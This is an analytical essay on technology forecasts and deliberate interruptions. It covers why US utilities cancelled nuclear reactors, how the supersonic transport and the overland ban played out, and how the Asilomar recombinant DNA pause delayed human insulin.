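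### Why utilities cancelled a hundred reactors

Between 1972 and 1982, American utilities cancelled 100 reactors with a combined capacity of 110 GW, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives the reasons, taken from regulators' written decisions or from the utilities. Many reactors were cancelled for more than one reason.

| Reason | Reactors |
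|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Regulatory changes and uncertainty | 38 |
| Loss of cost advantage over alternatives | 18 |
| Refusal of certification by a state | 6 |

The study's summary gives the regulatory figure as 37, but the main text and detailed table give 38. No utility gave regulation as its only reason for cancelling a reactor. Five reactors were cancelled solely because of finance, and five solely because another source of power had become cheaper.

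The study's own evidence shows that deliberate prevention accounts for more than the six reactors in a hundred that a quick reading suggests. A separate list of other reasons includes local opposition to a plant on Cayuga Lake in New York and a 1976 California law that barred new nuclear sites until the problem of waste disposal was solved. This moratorium had no fixed end and contributed to the cancellation of two reactors at Sundesert.

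The five main reasons came up 158 times for 100 reactors, and they overlap because each could lead to the next. A utility that expected slower growth in demand might postpone a reactor. The delay added interest charges and left more time for safety requirements to change, which raised the cost further. The higher cost made it harder to borrow the rest of the money. When the utility finally gave up, it could truthfully have blamed demand, finance, regulation or the price of coal.

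State officials also had some choice about which reason to give. Wisconsin's regulators refused to certify the Tyrone 1 reactor, and two of the three commissioners said there was too little demand for it. In the same decision, the regulators ordered a study of a coal plant on the site with about the same capacity as the main utility's share of the reactor. Critics alleged that the real motive was hostility to nuclear power. Even the lack of finance was partly political, because state commissions set electricity prices and consumer groups pressed them to keep prices low.

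Utilities had a financial motive to blame outsiders for abandoned reactors, because regulators would normally let them recover the cost from customers only if they had spent the money prudently. The EIA researchers checked whether each reason the utilities gave fitted conditions across the industry, but they did not examine the individual decisions. They also warned that how often a reason was mentioned was an imprecise guide to its importance.

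The demand explanation fits those conditions. Until 1972, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, which would double it within about ten years. By 1982 their forecasts for different regions ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%, and at 3% a year demand takes 23 years to double. But slower demand growth should have affected coal, oil and gas plants too, and in the same period utilities cancelled only 39 of those, with about a fifth of the capacity. According to the study, reactors were more vulnerable because they took longer to build and their costs were higher and harder to predict.

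### The reactors nobody ordered

The 110 GW of cancelled reactors accounts for only about 15% of the gap between the AEC's minimum forecast for 2000 and actual American capacity. Even if utilities had completed every reactor they ordered, the country would have had at most about 246 GW, less than a third of that minimum. Most of the missing reactors were never ordered, so no one had to give a reason for not building them.

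World electricity figures give a rough idea of how much of the wider shortfall came from slower demand. In *Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 article for the IAEA, Krymm and Charpentier cut the forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW and also forecast world electricity use. At the midpoints of their ranges, reactors would supply 7,430 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) out of 24,050, or 31%. Reactors actually supplied 2,448 terawatt-hours in 2000. The IAEA put this at about 16% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 15,300.

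If nuclear power had kept its 31% share of that smaller total, it would have produced about 4,700 terawatt-hours, so slower demand accounts for 54% of the shortfall. But if demand had grown as forecast and the nuclear share had still been only 16%, reactors would have produced about 3,850 terawatt-hours, and slower demand would account for just 28%. The percentages differ because the effects of demand and market share multiply, and neither order of calculation is more correct. Slower demand could reasonably account for anything from a quarter to a half of the shortfall. The rest is market share that nuclear power lost to other fuels, and prevention is only one possible reason for that loss.

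The French government treated nuclear power as a technical and administrative matter, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that protest had no substantial effect on the country's programme. Even so, the forecast for French capacity in 2000 fell by 49% between 1975 and 1982, from 170 GW to 86 GW. Over the same years, the forecast fell by 75% for West Germany, where citizens had stopped four plants through the courts, and by 85% for the United States.

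Forecasts could therefore halve with hardly any deliberate prevention. The further fall in West Germany and the United States was not necessarily due to prevention, because the countries differed in other ways. France had a strong motive to avoid importing energy, for example, while parts of the United States had cheap coal nearby. The comparison makes it unlikely that prevention explains the whole shortfall, but it cannot show what American utilities would have built without prevention.

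### Regulation through cost and delay

Regulators could stop a reactor without refusing a licence, by requiring changes to a half-built plant or by taking so long over a decision that the utility turned to coal. The EIA researchers thought that regulation alone was never enough to justify a cancellation, but that it could create sufficient conditions for one by adding time and cost.

Delay was expensive because utilities owed interest on borrowed money long before they had any electricity to sell. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a reactor at a steady rate, with interest at 10% a year, close to what utilities paid on new bonds in the mid-1970s. If construction takes six years, the total cost with interest is $1.37 billion. If it takes ten years, the total is $1.72 billion, 25% more for the same reactor.

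The average reported cost of new American reactors rose from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, far faster than general inflation. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), the economists Montgomery and Quirk concluded that costs rose before 1970 mainly because of bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and licensing officials. After 1970, they concluded, the main cause was "intervenors", people who formally contested licences and won environmental reviews and stricter safety standards that then applied to every plant. If they are right, regulation mattered much more than the 1983 count suggests, because it also led to many of the complaints about finance and lost cost advantage.

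International comparisons partly support this view. Reactors in the United States cost about 80% more than in France and about 30% more than in Japan, and American builders used almost ten times as many engineering hours during construction as builders in any other country surveyed. But American costs were comparable with those in Sweden and West Germany.

There are good replies to this argument. Montgomery and Quirk themselves found that some of the longer delays came from utilities that postponed construction because demand was weak or money was short. Such delays add the same interest as those caused by regulators, and the final bill does not show which kind occurred. Their ranking of causes is also a judgement, because they thought the data too poor to estimate each cause statistically and wrote a history of the industry instead.

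A more basic reply is that some of the rules corrected real faults. As larger reactors came into service, operators discovered safety problems that designers had not foreseen. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994), by the government economists Gielecki and Hewlett, describes corrosion and cracking in 1970s reactors that went beyond what engineers had expected and had nothing to do with new regulation. A forecast that assumes no interruption should include the cost of fixing a dangerous design, because the fix is part of the engineering work. The cost of a slow or needlessly changeable licensing process is closer to deliberate prevention. Gielecki and Hewlett found both kinds of cost, but nobody has separated them in the cancellation figures.

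### Accidents as interruptions

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Federal regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months, then required approved evacuation plans before licensing a plant. The accident was a failure of the technology, but the brief licensing halt was deliberate prevention.

Three Mile Island explains only part of the industry's decline, which began before the 1979 accident. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979. Capacity barely grew between 1978 and 1980, but by 1990 it had almost doubled, from 52 to 100 GW, as utilities finished reactors they had ordered years earlier. The new rules kept existing plants idle for longer, and Gielecki and Hewlett report that American reactors were out of service more than 30% of the time in every year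 from 1979 to 1989.

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine had more effect on policy in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Germany immediately shut eight of its 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in 2023. Japan took all its reactors out of service and began to restart them in 2015.

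Some governments have since changed their minds. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in the same year the Italian cabinet backed a bill to allow reactors again. Sweden's parliament decided after a 1980 referendum to finish the reactors under construction and build no more, but voted in 2010 to allow replacements. That reversal came too late to matter for a forecast of Swedish capacity in 2000. Even with the ban on new projects, Sweden got 39% of its electricity from reactors that year.

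Forecasters in the 1970s could have seen that the growth they predicted would make accidents more likely, even though they could not have predicted these particular accidents. By the end of 2019 the world's reactors had run for a combined 18,329 years, according to the European Nuclear Society's *operating experience with nuclear power plants*. Three accidents in that time led to major changes in policy, or about one for every 6,100 years of operation. At that rate, 440 reactors would have one such accident every 14 years. The 3,600 GW of the reference case, if built as one-gigawatt reactors, would have had one every 20 months.

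Three accidents are too few to estimate a precise accident rate, and engineers made reactors safer after each one. But here too, faster progress would have made an interruption more likely, because each extra reactor would have added to the chance of an accident that could prompt governments to stop building.

### Correction and over-correction

By 1980 the IAEA's forecasters had lowered their projections, but even the low end of Krymm and Charpentier's range was almost three times the capacity that existed in 2000. They argued that economics could not explain the fall in new orders after 1974 and blamed "human and political factors". They hoped that attitudes to nuclear power would become more rational as oil and gas ran short. They still drew on governments' stated objectives for their projections, although they knew that governments kept revising those objectives.

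Later forecasts were too low rather than too high. The trade magazine NEI (2005) reported that the EIA had reviewed its old projections and found that those of nuclear power for 2000 were consistently too low, even in the 1999 edition. The EIA attributed this to pessimism after Chernobyl and over the problem of nuclear waste. It had not foreseen that owners would extend the lives of old reactors and run them for more of the year. American nuclear capacity fell slightly during the 1990s, but output rose by 31%.

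The EIA then raised its projection of world nuclear capacity in 2020 from about 303 GW, made in 2000, to 411 GW by 2005. Actual capacity in August 2020 was 389 GW, so the first projection was 22% too low and the second 6% too high. Both were far more accurate than the forecasts of the 1970s, but they were also easier to make, because most of the reactors that would run in 2020 already existed.

Unlike Goodman and Krymm, the 2005 edition also gave alternatives to its main projection, which was 422 GW for 2025. It projected 297 GW if countries dismantled their nuclear programmes and 570 GW if the industry revived. The world had 377 GW at the end of 2025, according to Liu and Meng (2026) in *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The main projection was too high, but a reader who had planned for the whole range would have been prepared for the result.

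Forecasts are now rising again. Liu and Meng report that in 2026 the IAEA raised its projections for the sixth year running, to between 696 and 1,284 GW in 2060. News reports have concentrated on the upper figure, as in ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026). The lower figure is slightly less than double today's capacity. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, is more explicit about its assumptions. Its *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* gives 1,467 GW by 2050 if existing reactors run for up to 80 years, every reactor now planned or proposed enters service, and governments meet their national targets. The record since 1975 suggests that an unconditional forecast should be a good deal lower.

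The IEA has raised its forecast as well. It expects the energy disruption caused by war in the Middle East to strengthen the revival of nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). A war can speed up one technology while it holds back others. Goodman and Krymm also expected the oil crisis of 1973–74 to strengthen nuclear power, but the slowdown in electricity demand that followed became the most common reason for cancelling American reactors.

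## Supersonic passenger flight: forecasts with and without a ban over land

In the 1960s most of the aviation industry expected airline passengers to fly faster than sound within about ten years. The industry also knew that governments might ban supersonic flight over land even if the aircraft worked, because an aircraft at that speed makes a loud bang on the ground along its whole route. Forecasters of the supersonic transport (SST) therefore faced a more specific risk than the political constraints that nuclear forecasters of the 1970s wrote about, which nobody could quantify. The US government measured the public's reaction to the noise in 1964.

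### The market in 1967

According to FlightGlobal, forecasts presented at a 1967 technical conference of the International Air Transport Association predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic transports (SSTs) between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, predicted that its own share would be "at least 250". Boeing made the main deck of its 747 wide enough for two shipping containers side by side, because it expected the 747 to carry freight once SSTs had taken over its passengers.

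The US government was paying for an American SST through a programme run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, within days of learning that Pan American Airways had taken options on six Concordes. In *The Supersonic Transport*, an FAA paper from about 1967, Powers and Power estimated a potential market of up to 1,200 aircraft. They expected the government to recover its investment of about $1.2 billion once the manufacturer had delivered 300.

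Neither the 1,250 figure nor the 1,200 figure came with a stated assumption about supersonic flight over land. Powers and Power expected the first SSTs to serve mainly international routes, and thought lighter, quieter ones for domestic routes would probably follow. But according to Primack and von Hippel's history of the American programme, *The Supersonic Transport*, the FAA assumed in many of its market assessments that SSTs could fly supersonically over land.

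Whether a forecast assumes a ban over land can change its result several times over. SpaceWorks, an engineering firm working under a NASA contract, recently estimated that adding overland domestic US routes would enlarge the potential market about sixfold for an aircraft flying at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound. At Mach 5, those routes would add almost nothing, because very few are long enough for the aircraft to spend even half an hour at cruising speed. These estimates count passengers on modern routes, so they can't be used to correct the 1967 figures, but they suggest how large a difference a forecaster could hide by not stating whether the forecast assumes a ban.

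### The boom and the Oklahoma City test

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which combine into shock waves that people below hear as a boom like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, across a strip tens of miles wide, though many people thought it happened only at the moment when the aircraft "broke the sound barrier".

Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure is about 2,100 psf, so even a loud boom changes it only slightly, though very abruptly. Kennedy's proposal to Congress limited the American SST to 2 psf while accelerating and 1.5 psf while cruising. It predicted public acceptance at 1 psf, scattered reaction at 1.5, and probable reaction at 2, particularly at night.

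The FAA tested community reactions to sonic booms in Oklahoma City between February and July 1964. Fighter aircraft flew over the area about eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon, and produced 1,253 booms. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported interviews with almost 3,000 adults. Interviewers questioned the same people three times and described the study as a general survey about life in the area, without revealing its purpose.

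| Period | Typical boom under the flight path (psf) | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Final weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

Borsky called the final 73% an overwhelming majority. He thought annoyance had risen mainly because the booms grew stronger, though longer exposure might also have contributed. Fewer than 5% of residents complained to the FAA, but 70% did not know where to complain, and only 14% thought complaining had a good chance of achieving anything. According to Primack and von Hippel, there were still more than 15,000 complaints and almost 5,000 damage claims, which led to payments of $218,000. Engineers found no significant damage to the test houses, but over 40% of residents believed the booms had damaged their own homes.

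Applying the 73% to the whole country would have been risky. The test included no booms at night. Almost a third of residents had personal or family connections with the aviation industry, although Borsky found no sign that these connections biased their answers. People's beliefs mattered more. At the end of the test, 92% of those who thought the SST essential, local booms unavoidable and damage unlikely could accept the booms, compared with 57% of those with the opposite beliefs. Even if the 73% had held everywhere, more than a quarter of the people under every route would have felt unable to live with the noise.

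### Quiet or profitable

The FAA therefore had good evidence of resistance by early 1965. In October 1966 Major General Jewell Maxwell, who ran the SST programme, asked Boeing whether it was practical to build an SST quiet enough for regular flights over inhabited areas. Boeing (1966) replied that an SST with its sonic boom limited to 1.2 psf would have direct operating costs about 60% higher than those of the subsonic jets it would compete with in 1974. With a limit of 1.6 psf, the level that had seriously annoyed most people in Oklahoma City, costs would still be 35% higher. These estimates were optimistic, and Boeing thought there was little chance of a market for such an aircraft.

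Boeing had planned to give the larger, louder model for international routes a wing that swung back in flight, but gave up on it in 1968 because the machinery was too heavy. The aircraft would now have to be either less economical or even bigger and louder, and the FAA chose the second option. An anonymous official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight reached 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and the expected boom rose to 2 psf while cruising and 3.5 psf while accelerating.

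In the same year, Maxwell said he believed people would come to accept the sonic boom, as they had accepted the unpleasant side effects of other advances in transport. Powers and Power thought people would get used to it as they had to a backfiring car. In Oklahoma City, however, acceptance had fallen with each round of interviews.

The FAA assumed that SSTs would be allowed to fly over land, so it also missed a connection between the risk of commercial failure and the risk of a ban. A heavier SST earned more per flight but made a louder boom, so the designs most likely to succeed commercially were also the most likely to provoke a ban. A forecaster who multiplied separate estimates of the chance of a profitable design and the chance of permission would have been too optimistic.

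### Congress cancels, then the FAA bans

William Shurcliff, a physicist and administrator at Harvard and MIT's electron accelerator, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the Harvard biologist John Edsall in March 1967. He ran it from home in the evenings. The league grew to about 4,000 members, and newspapers widely reprinted his "bang zone" maps of the areas that would hear regular booms. His handbook on the supersonic transport, which became a paperback in 1970, sold more than 100,000 copies.

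President Nixon commissioned two reviews when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. In the government's own review, one panel expected a very high percentage of the people affected to find the sonic boom intolerable. Another had serious doubts that the SST could compete with subsonic jets, and a third thought the threat of foreign competition was not materialising because Concorde's prospects were so poor. The other review, by outside experts, recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the SST anyway in September, saying he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport. His transportation secretary promised that it would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States.

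Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. The ban on civil sonic booms over land came later, though the FAA had proposed it in April 1970, according to JDA Solutions' *SST’s promise of speed and new science may be slowed by ANTI-NOISE*. Primack and von Hippel date the final rule to 1972, but the FAA's own *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) dates it to 1973. The rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the country without special authorisation. The FAA said at the time that it wanted to protect the public from booms, not to prohibit speed as such, but that researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of exposure.

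The Niskanen Center, a think tank, uses this order of events to argue that the American programme failed on its own, as a badly designed government project. The dates do rule out the simplest version of the claim that the ban ended the programme, but people can act on a ban they expect. Chatham and Huddle (1971) noted in *The Supersonic Transport*, a study for Congress, that there was already a tacit understanding that the SST would fly supersonically only over oceans. They thought this would reduce its economic advantage. Congress was therefore voting on an aircraft that had already lost many of its potential routes.

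Whether the vote itself was deliberate prevention is also debatable, because Congress stopped funding an SST but did not forbid anyone to build one. Bugos (1976) reports in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* that manufacturers never agreed to finance the project alone, and that the government's share of the cost rose from 75% to 90%. She thought airlines left to themselves would probably have waited at least 10 to 15 years before committing to an SST. On that view, there would have been no American programme to interrupt without the subsidy. But Bugos also blamed the louder 1968 design for much of the public opposition, so the boom, as well as the cost, contributed to the vote.

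### Would airlines have bought it anyway?

A forecast made after the ban helps separate the ban's effect from that of the aircraft's cost. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment studied the prospects for a new generation of SSTs and took the American restrictions as given. Its chapter on scenarios, *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, puts the market at 300 to 500 aircraft by 2010 on ocean routes alone. The researchers rounded this to 400 and valued the sales at $50 billion in 1979 dollars, about a third of the expected market for long-range aircraft, but no manufacturer sold any new-generation SSTs.

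| Forecast | Assumption about flight over land | Aircraft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline conference, 1967, for 1972–78 | Not stated | 1,250 | 14 Concordes sold |
| British Aircraft Corporation, for 1972–78 | Not stated | At least 250 | 14 Concordes sold |
| Powers and Power, about 1967 | Not stated | Up to 1,200 | American SST cancelled |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1980, by 2010 | No supersonic flight over US land | 300–500 | None sold |

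The ban alone cannot explain why the 1980 forecast overstated sales, because the forecast already allowed for it. The forecast was also conditional on somebody being able to develop an economically viable and environmentally acceptable SST. This condition is much broader than a no-interruption clause, because it excludes commercial failure as well as prohibition. A reader who gave such an aircraft a one-in-four chance should have expected about 100 sales on average, with zero the most likely number. The researchers included a base case in which nobody built a new SST before 2010, and it proved correct, but they gave none of their scenarios a probability.

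The study's *Summary of Findings* gives reasons to doubt that the condition would hold. A new SST would burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic aircraft of the same size, so a rise in fuel prices would hurt it more. Airports were likely to impose stricter noise limits, and manufacturers might not commit themselves until they knew the limits. Design and development would cost about $2 billion and preparing for production another $5 billion to $7 billion, more than any one company could afford. In the SST's favour, it could carry twice as many passengers a day on long routes, and the cost gap with subsonic aircraft had been shrinking for decades.

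Concorde had the same problems in service. It used almost three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as subsonic aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights*. Its makers built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and sold 14, all to the state-owned airlines of Britain and France. All other orders fell through. Tickets cost about twice the normal first-class fare, and once the novelty wore off the aircraft often flew less than half full. In the first five years British Airways lost £10.4 million on Concorde and Air France lost £36.7 million, even though their governments had paid the development costs. The airlines reported profits in some later years. Both stopped flying it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

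Some of those losses came on the routes that suited Concorde best, such as London to New York, where the ban over land made little difference. This is the strongest evidence that cost mattered more than regulation. But other countries also restricted Concorde, and bans reportedly covered nearly half of its planned routes. More routes would have spread the fixed costs over more flights, though they would not have reduced the fuel needed for each seat.

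A larger market would also have made each aircraft cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated start-up costs of $7 billion to $9 billion, which come to between $17.5 million and $22.5 million per aircraft if 400 are built, and between $5.8 million and $7.5 million if 1,200 are built. The saving is about a tenth of the $125 million price implied by the sales estimate. Workers also become faster with practice, so a long production run would save more than this, but the saving would have to be very large to offset the cost of the extra fuel.

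The case against the ban is stronger for the decades after Concorde. The 1973 rule limited speed, not noise, so a manufacturer who designed a quiet SST could not sell it for supersonic flights over the United States. *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, argues that banning a whole category of activity suppresses experimentation. A firm had little reason to spend billions on a quieter aircraft in the hope that the FAA would change the rule. The FAA had provided special authorisations, partly so that future aircraft could show that their booms did not reach the ground, but these covered only tests, not passenger services. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a technical solution to the boom was many years away, so the ban probably held back little progress at first and more as the technology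 improved.

The SSTs of the 1960s and 1970s therefore seem to have failed mainly because of cost, and the expected ban made a weak business case worse. As with reactors, nobody can divide the shortfall exactly between regulation and economics, because each affected the other.

### A noise limit instead of a speed limit

In June 2025 an executive order told the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the agency proposed to replace it with a limit of 0.11 psf at the surface. Pilots would initially meet this limit by Mach cutoff, which means flying at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground (AIN, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). Maxwell had asked Boeing about this idea in 1966.

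The limit is about a tenth of the overpressure in the quietest weeks of the Oklahoma City test, and an eighteenth of what Boeing's 1968 design would have produced at cruise. The rule would therefore not create the conditions that the FAA's forecasters assumed in the 1960s, because their SST would still be illegal over land. A forecast that assumes only that "the ban ends" is ambiguous. Its author also needs to state the noise limit and whether the aircraft can meet it at a speed that passengers would pay extra for.

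The proposal also does not yet give complete permission to operate. AAAE's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule to Enable Supersonic Flight Over Land*, a summary for airport executives, points out that the proposal covers noise while cruising but not during take-off and landing. The FAA accepted comments until 17 August 2026, and the executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill on supersonic flight. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups had already signalled their opposition.

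New supersonic aircraft have taken longer than their makers predicted. In 2018 the American company Boom planned to test a two-seat demonstrator by the end of 2019 and deliver its first airliner as early as 2025. It demonstrated "boomless cruise" in February 2025 but has not yet delivered an airliner. The ban is a poor explanation for the demonstrator's delay, because the FAA can authorise test flights above Mach 1, as it did for another company, Hermeus, in *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026). NASA is testing a different approach with its X-59, which had flown by March 2026 and is shaped to soften the boom to a "thump".

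A new rule for cruising flight would leave in place other restrictions that now prevent commercial supersonic services, including those NASA lists on take-off and landing noise and engine emissions. NASA's studies suggest that an economically feasible market may exist for flights between Mach 2 and Mach 4, with the best profits at the lower end.

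## Genetic engineering: pauses that ended and bans that lasted

Genetic engineering changes an organism's DNA directly rather than through breeding. Since 1974, scientists and governments have halted parts of this work several times. One halt ended within seven months and others have lasted for decades, though some of the same scientists called for both kinds. Forecasts that gave a date are scarcer here than for nuclear power, and some of the best-known predictions had none.

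### Gene repair by 2000

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains one of the earliest forecasts in the field with specific dates. It used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered 49 possible advances, including chemical control over heredity. For each advance, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of happening.

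| Questionnaire | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| Third | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Fourth | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

The question changed between rounds. In the second questionnaire, the experts were asked when chemical control over heredity would be implemented. By the fourth, they were judging the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes. A ban on treatment could have made the second-round forecast wrong, but not the fourth-round one.

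The final forecast was good. Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first authorised trial of gene transfer in a patient in 1990, and in 2000 a French team reported that an added gene had restored the immune systems of babies born without working ones. On a stricter reading, which requires repairing the faulty gene itself, success came later. In 2025 American doctors reported treating a baby with a gene editor made for his particular mutation. A minority of the panel had expected gene repair to come late or never because they thought doctors would have to do it in the embryo, but all these patients were treated after birth.

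Gordon and Helmer also came across a hidden no-interruption clause in their weapons panel's forecasts. When asked when a weapon would be ready for use, the panel sometimes gave later dates than it had in earlier rounds. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the panel had tacitly assumed in the earlier rounds that somebody would decide to go ahead with the weapon.

### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s biochemists could cut DNA from two organisms and join the pieces into a single molecule, called recombinant DNA. A bacterium given this molecule copied it every time it divided. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard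 of the plan and insisted that she stop. Mertz dropped the project, and Berg held off as well.

Other laboratories soon managed similar experiments with less alarming genes. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for care with experiments that put animal genes into bacteria.

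The signatories admitted that their worries were about potential risks, not demonstrated ones. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They asked the NIH to set up a committee to do this work and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The meeting took place on time, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These ranged from a ban on eating in the laboratory to air locks and compulsory showers. The precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying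 DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. The pause lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or almost two years if it ended with the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the voluntary pause. Congress considered several bills to control the research but passed none.

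Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard University, imposed its own halt in July 1976, when the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments requiring the two highest levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council extended it by four months according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, or by three according to the newspaper's later *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council also appointed a board of citizens, including a doctor and a nurse, to study the risks. The board recommended that the research continue under special rules. In February 1977 the council adopted those rules and rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

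### How long the pause delayed insulin

Human insulin is a good case for measuring the delay because it was the first medical product of recombinant DNA to reach the market. Diabetics had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. Genentech, founded in 1976, assembled human insulin on 21 August 1978 from proteins made by bacteria, according to the company's *Cloning Insulin*. Regulators in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany approved it in 1982.

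The drug company Eli Lilly developed recombinant human insulin with Genentech. Johnson, Lilly's vice-president of research, described the interruptions in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983). Lilly stopped its own recombinant DNA work until after Asilomar. Later, the 10-litre limit ruled out industrial production. Lilly applied for an exemption in June 1979 and got permission to use 150-litre containers about four months later.

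The gaps between these dates add up to 27 months: seven from the letter to Asilomar, sixteen from Asilomar to the guidelines, and four for the exemption. This total overstates the delay, because Lilly was back at work during the sixteen months and could prepare for large-scale production during the last four. But it leaves out the time scientists lost after 1976 because some experiments required special laboratories.

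Genentech's competitors suffered most from those requirements. Teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required the highest level of containment. The dispute in Cambridge limited the Harvard group, which ended up copying rat genes in a high-containment laboratory in Britain. At UCSF, a researcher copied the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, and scientists there eventually destroyed the results. Genentech avoided the problem by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Arthur Riggs, who helped make the gene, later said that the controversy had influenced this change of plan. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have won.

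If the UCSF team could copy a rat gene in early 1977, a team free of all restrictions might have made human insulin in bacteria perhaps a year before Genentech did. In his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, a former NIH director, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters put the setback for the whole field at "2 or 3 years at the most". This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and Walters had some reason to think well of the NIH advisory committee's work because he had served three terms on it.

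A two-year delay makes only a modest difference to a ten-year forecast. Suppose that in 1974 someone had assumed a constant hazard rate and given genetic engineering a 50% chance of producing a commercial drug within ten years if nothing interrupted the work. If they had known that the work would stop for the first two years, they would have had to lower the chance to 43%, because only eight years of work would remain.

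There is no good forecast to test against this history. Johnson quotes a later remark in *Nature* that even optimists in 1975 would have expected commercial use to take a decade. It took seven years, including the pause. But the remark is a recollection of what people would have said, and it gives no probability. The optimists underestimated how fast the technology would develop, and that error outweighed the delay from the pause.

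The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) looked ahead 20 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* quotes the report's "crude estimates" of billions of dollars a year for dozens of chemicals. Genetically engineered drugs earned billions by 2001, but the forecast is still hard to score because the wording could mean billions for all the chemicals together or for each one.

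### Why the pause was short

The 1974 letter specified what had to happen before work could resume, asked a particular agency to do it, and set a rough date for a meeting. Anyone who wanted to extend the halt past that meeting would have had to argue for it. Without such arrangements, a moratorium continues by default, and the burden of argument falls on those who want to end it.

It also mattered that the scientists deciding at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, which gave them a strong reason to find a way to make them acceptable. The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore told the opening session that it would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses, and the committee did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who had proposed to talk about eugenics and the control of research. Critics have objected to the narrow agenda ever since. It probably shortened the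 pause, because three and a half days was enough time to agree on safety measures such as air locks, but not on who should control a new technology.

Within a few years, experiments suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978. If a laboratory worker had caught a new disease in 1977, the same arrangements might have led to a much longer halt. A forecaster in 1974 could have known the conditions in the letter, but not how the experiments would turn out.

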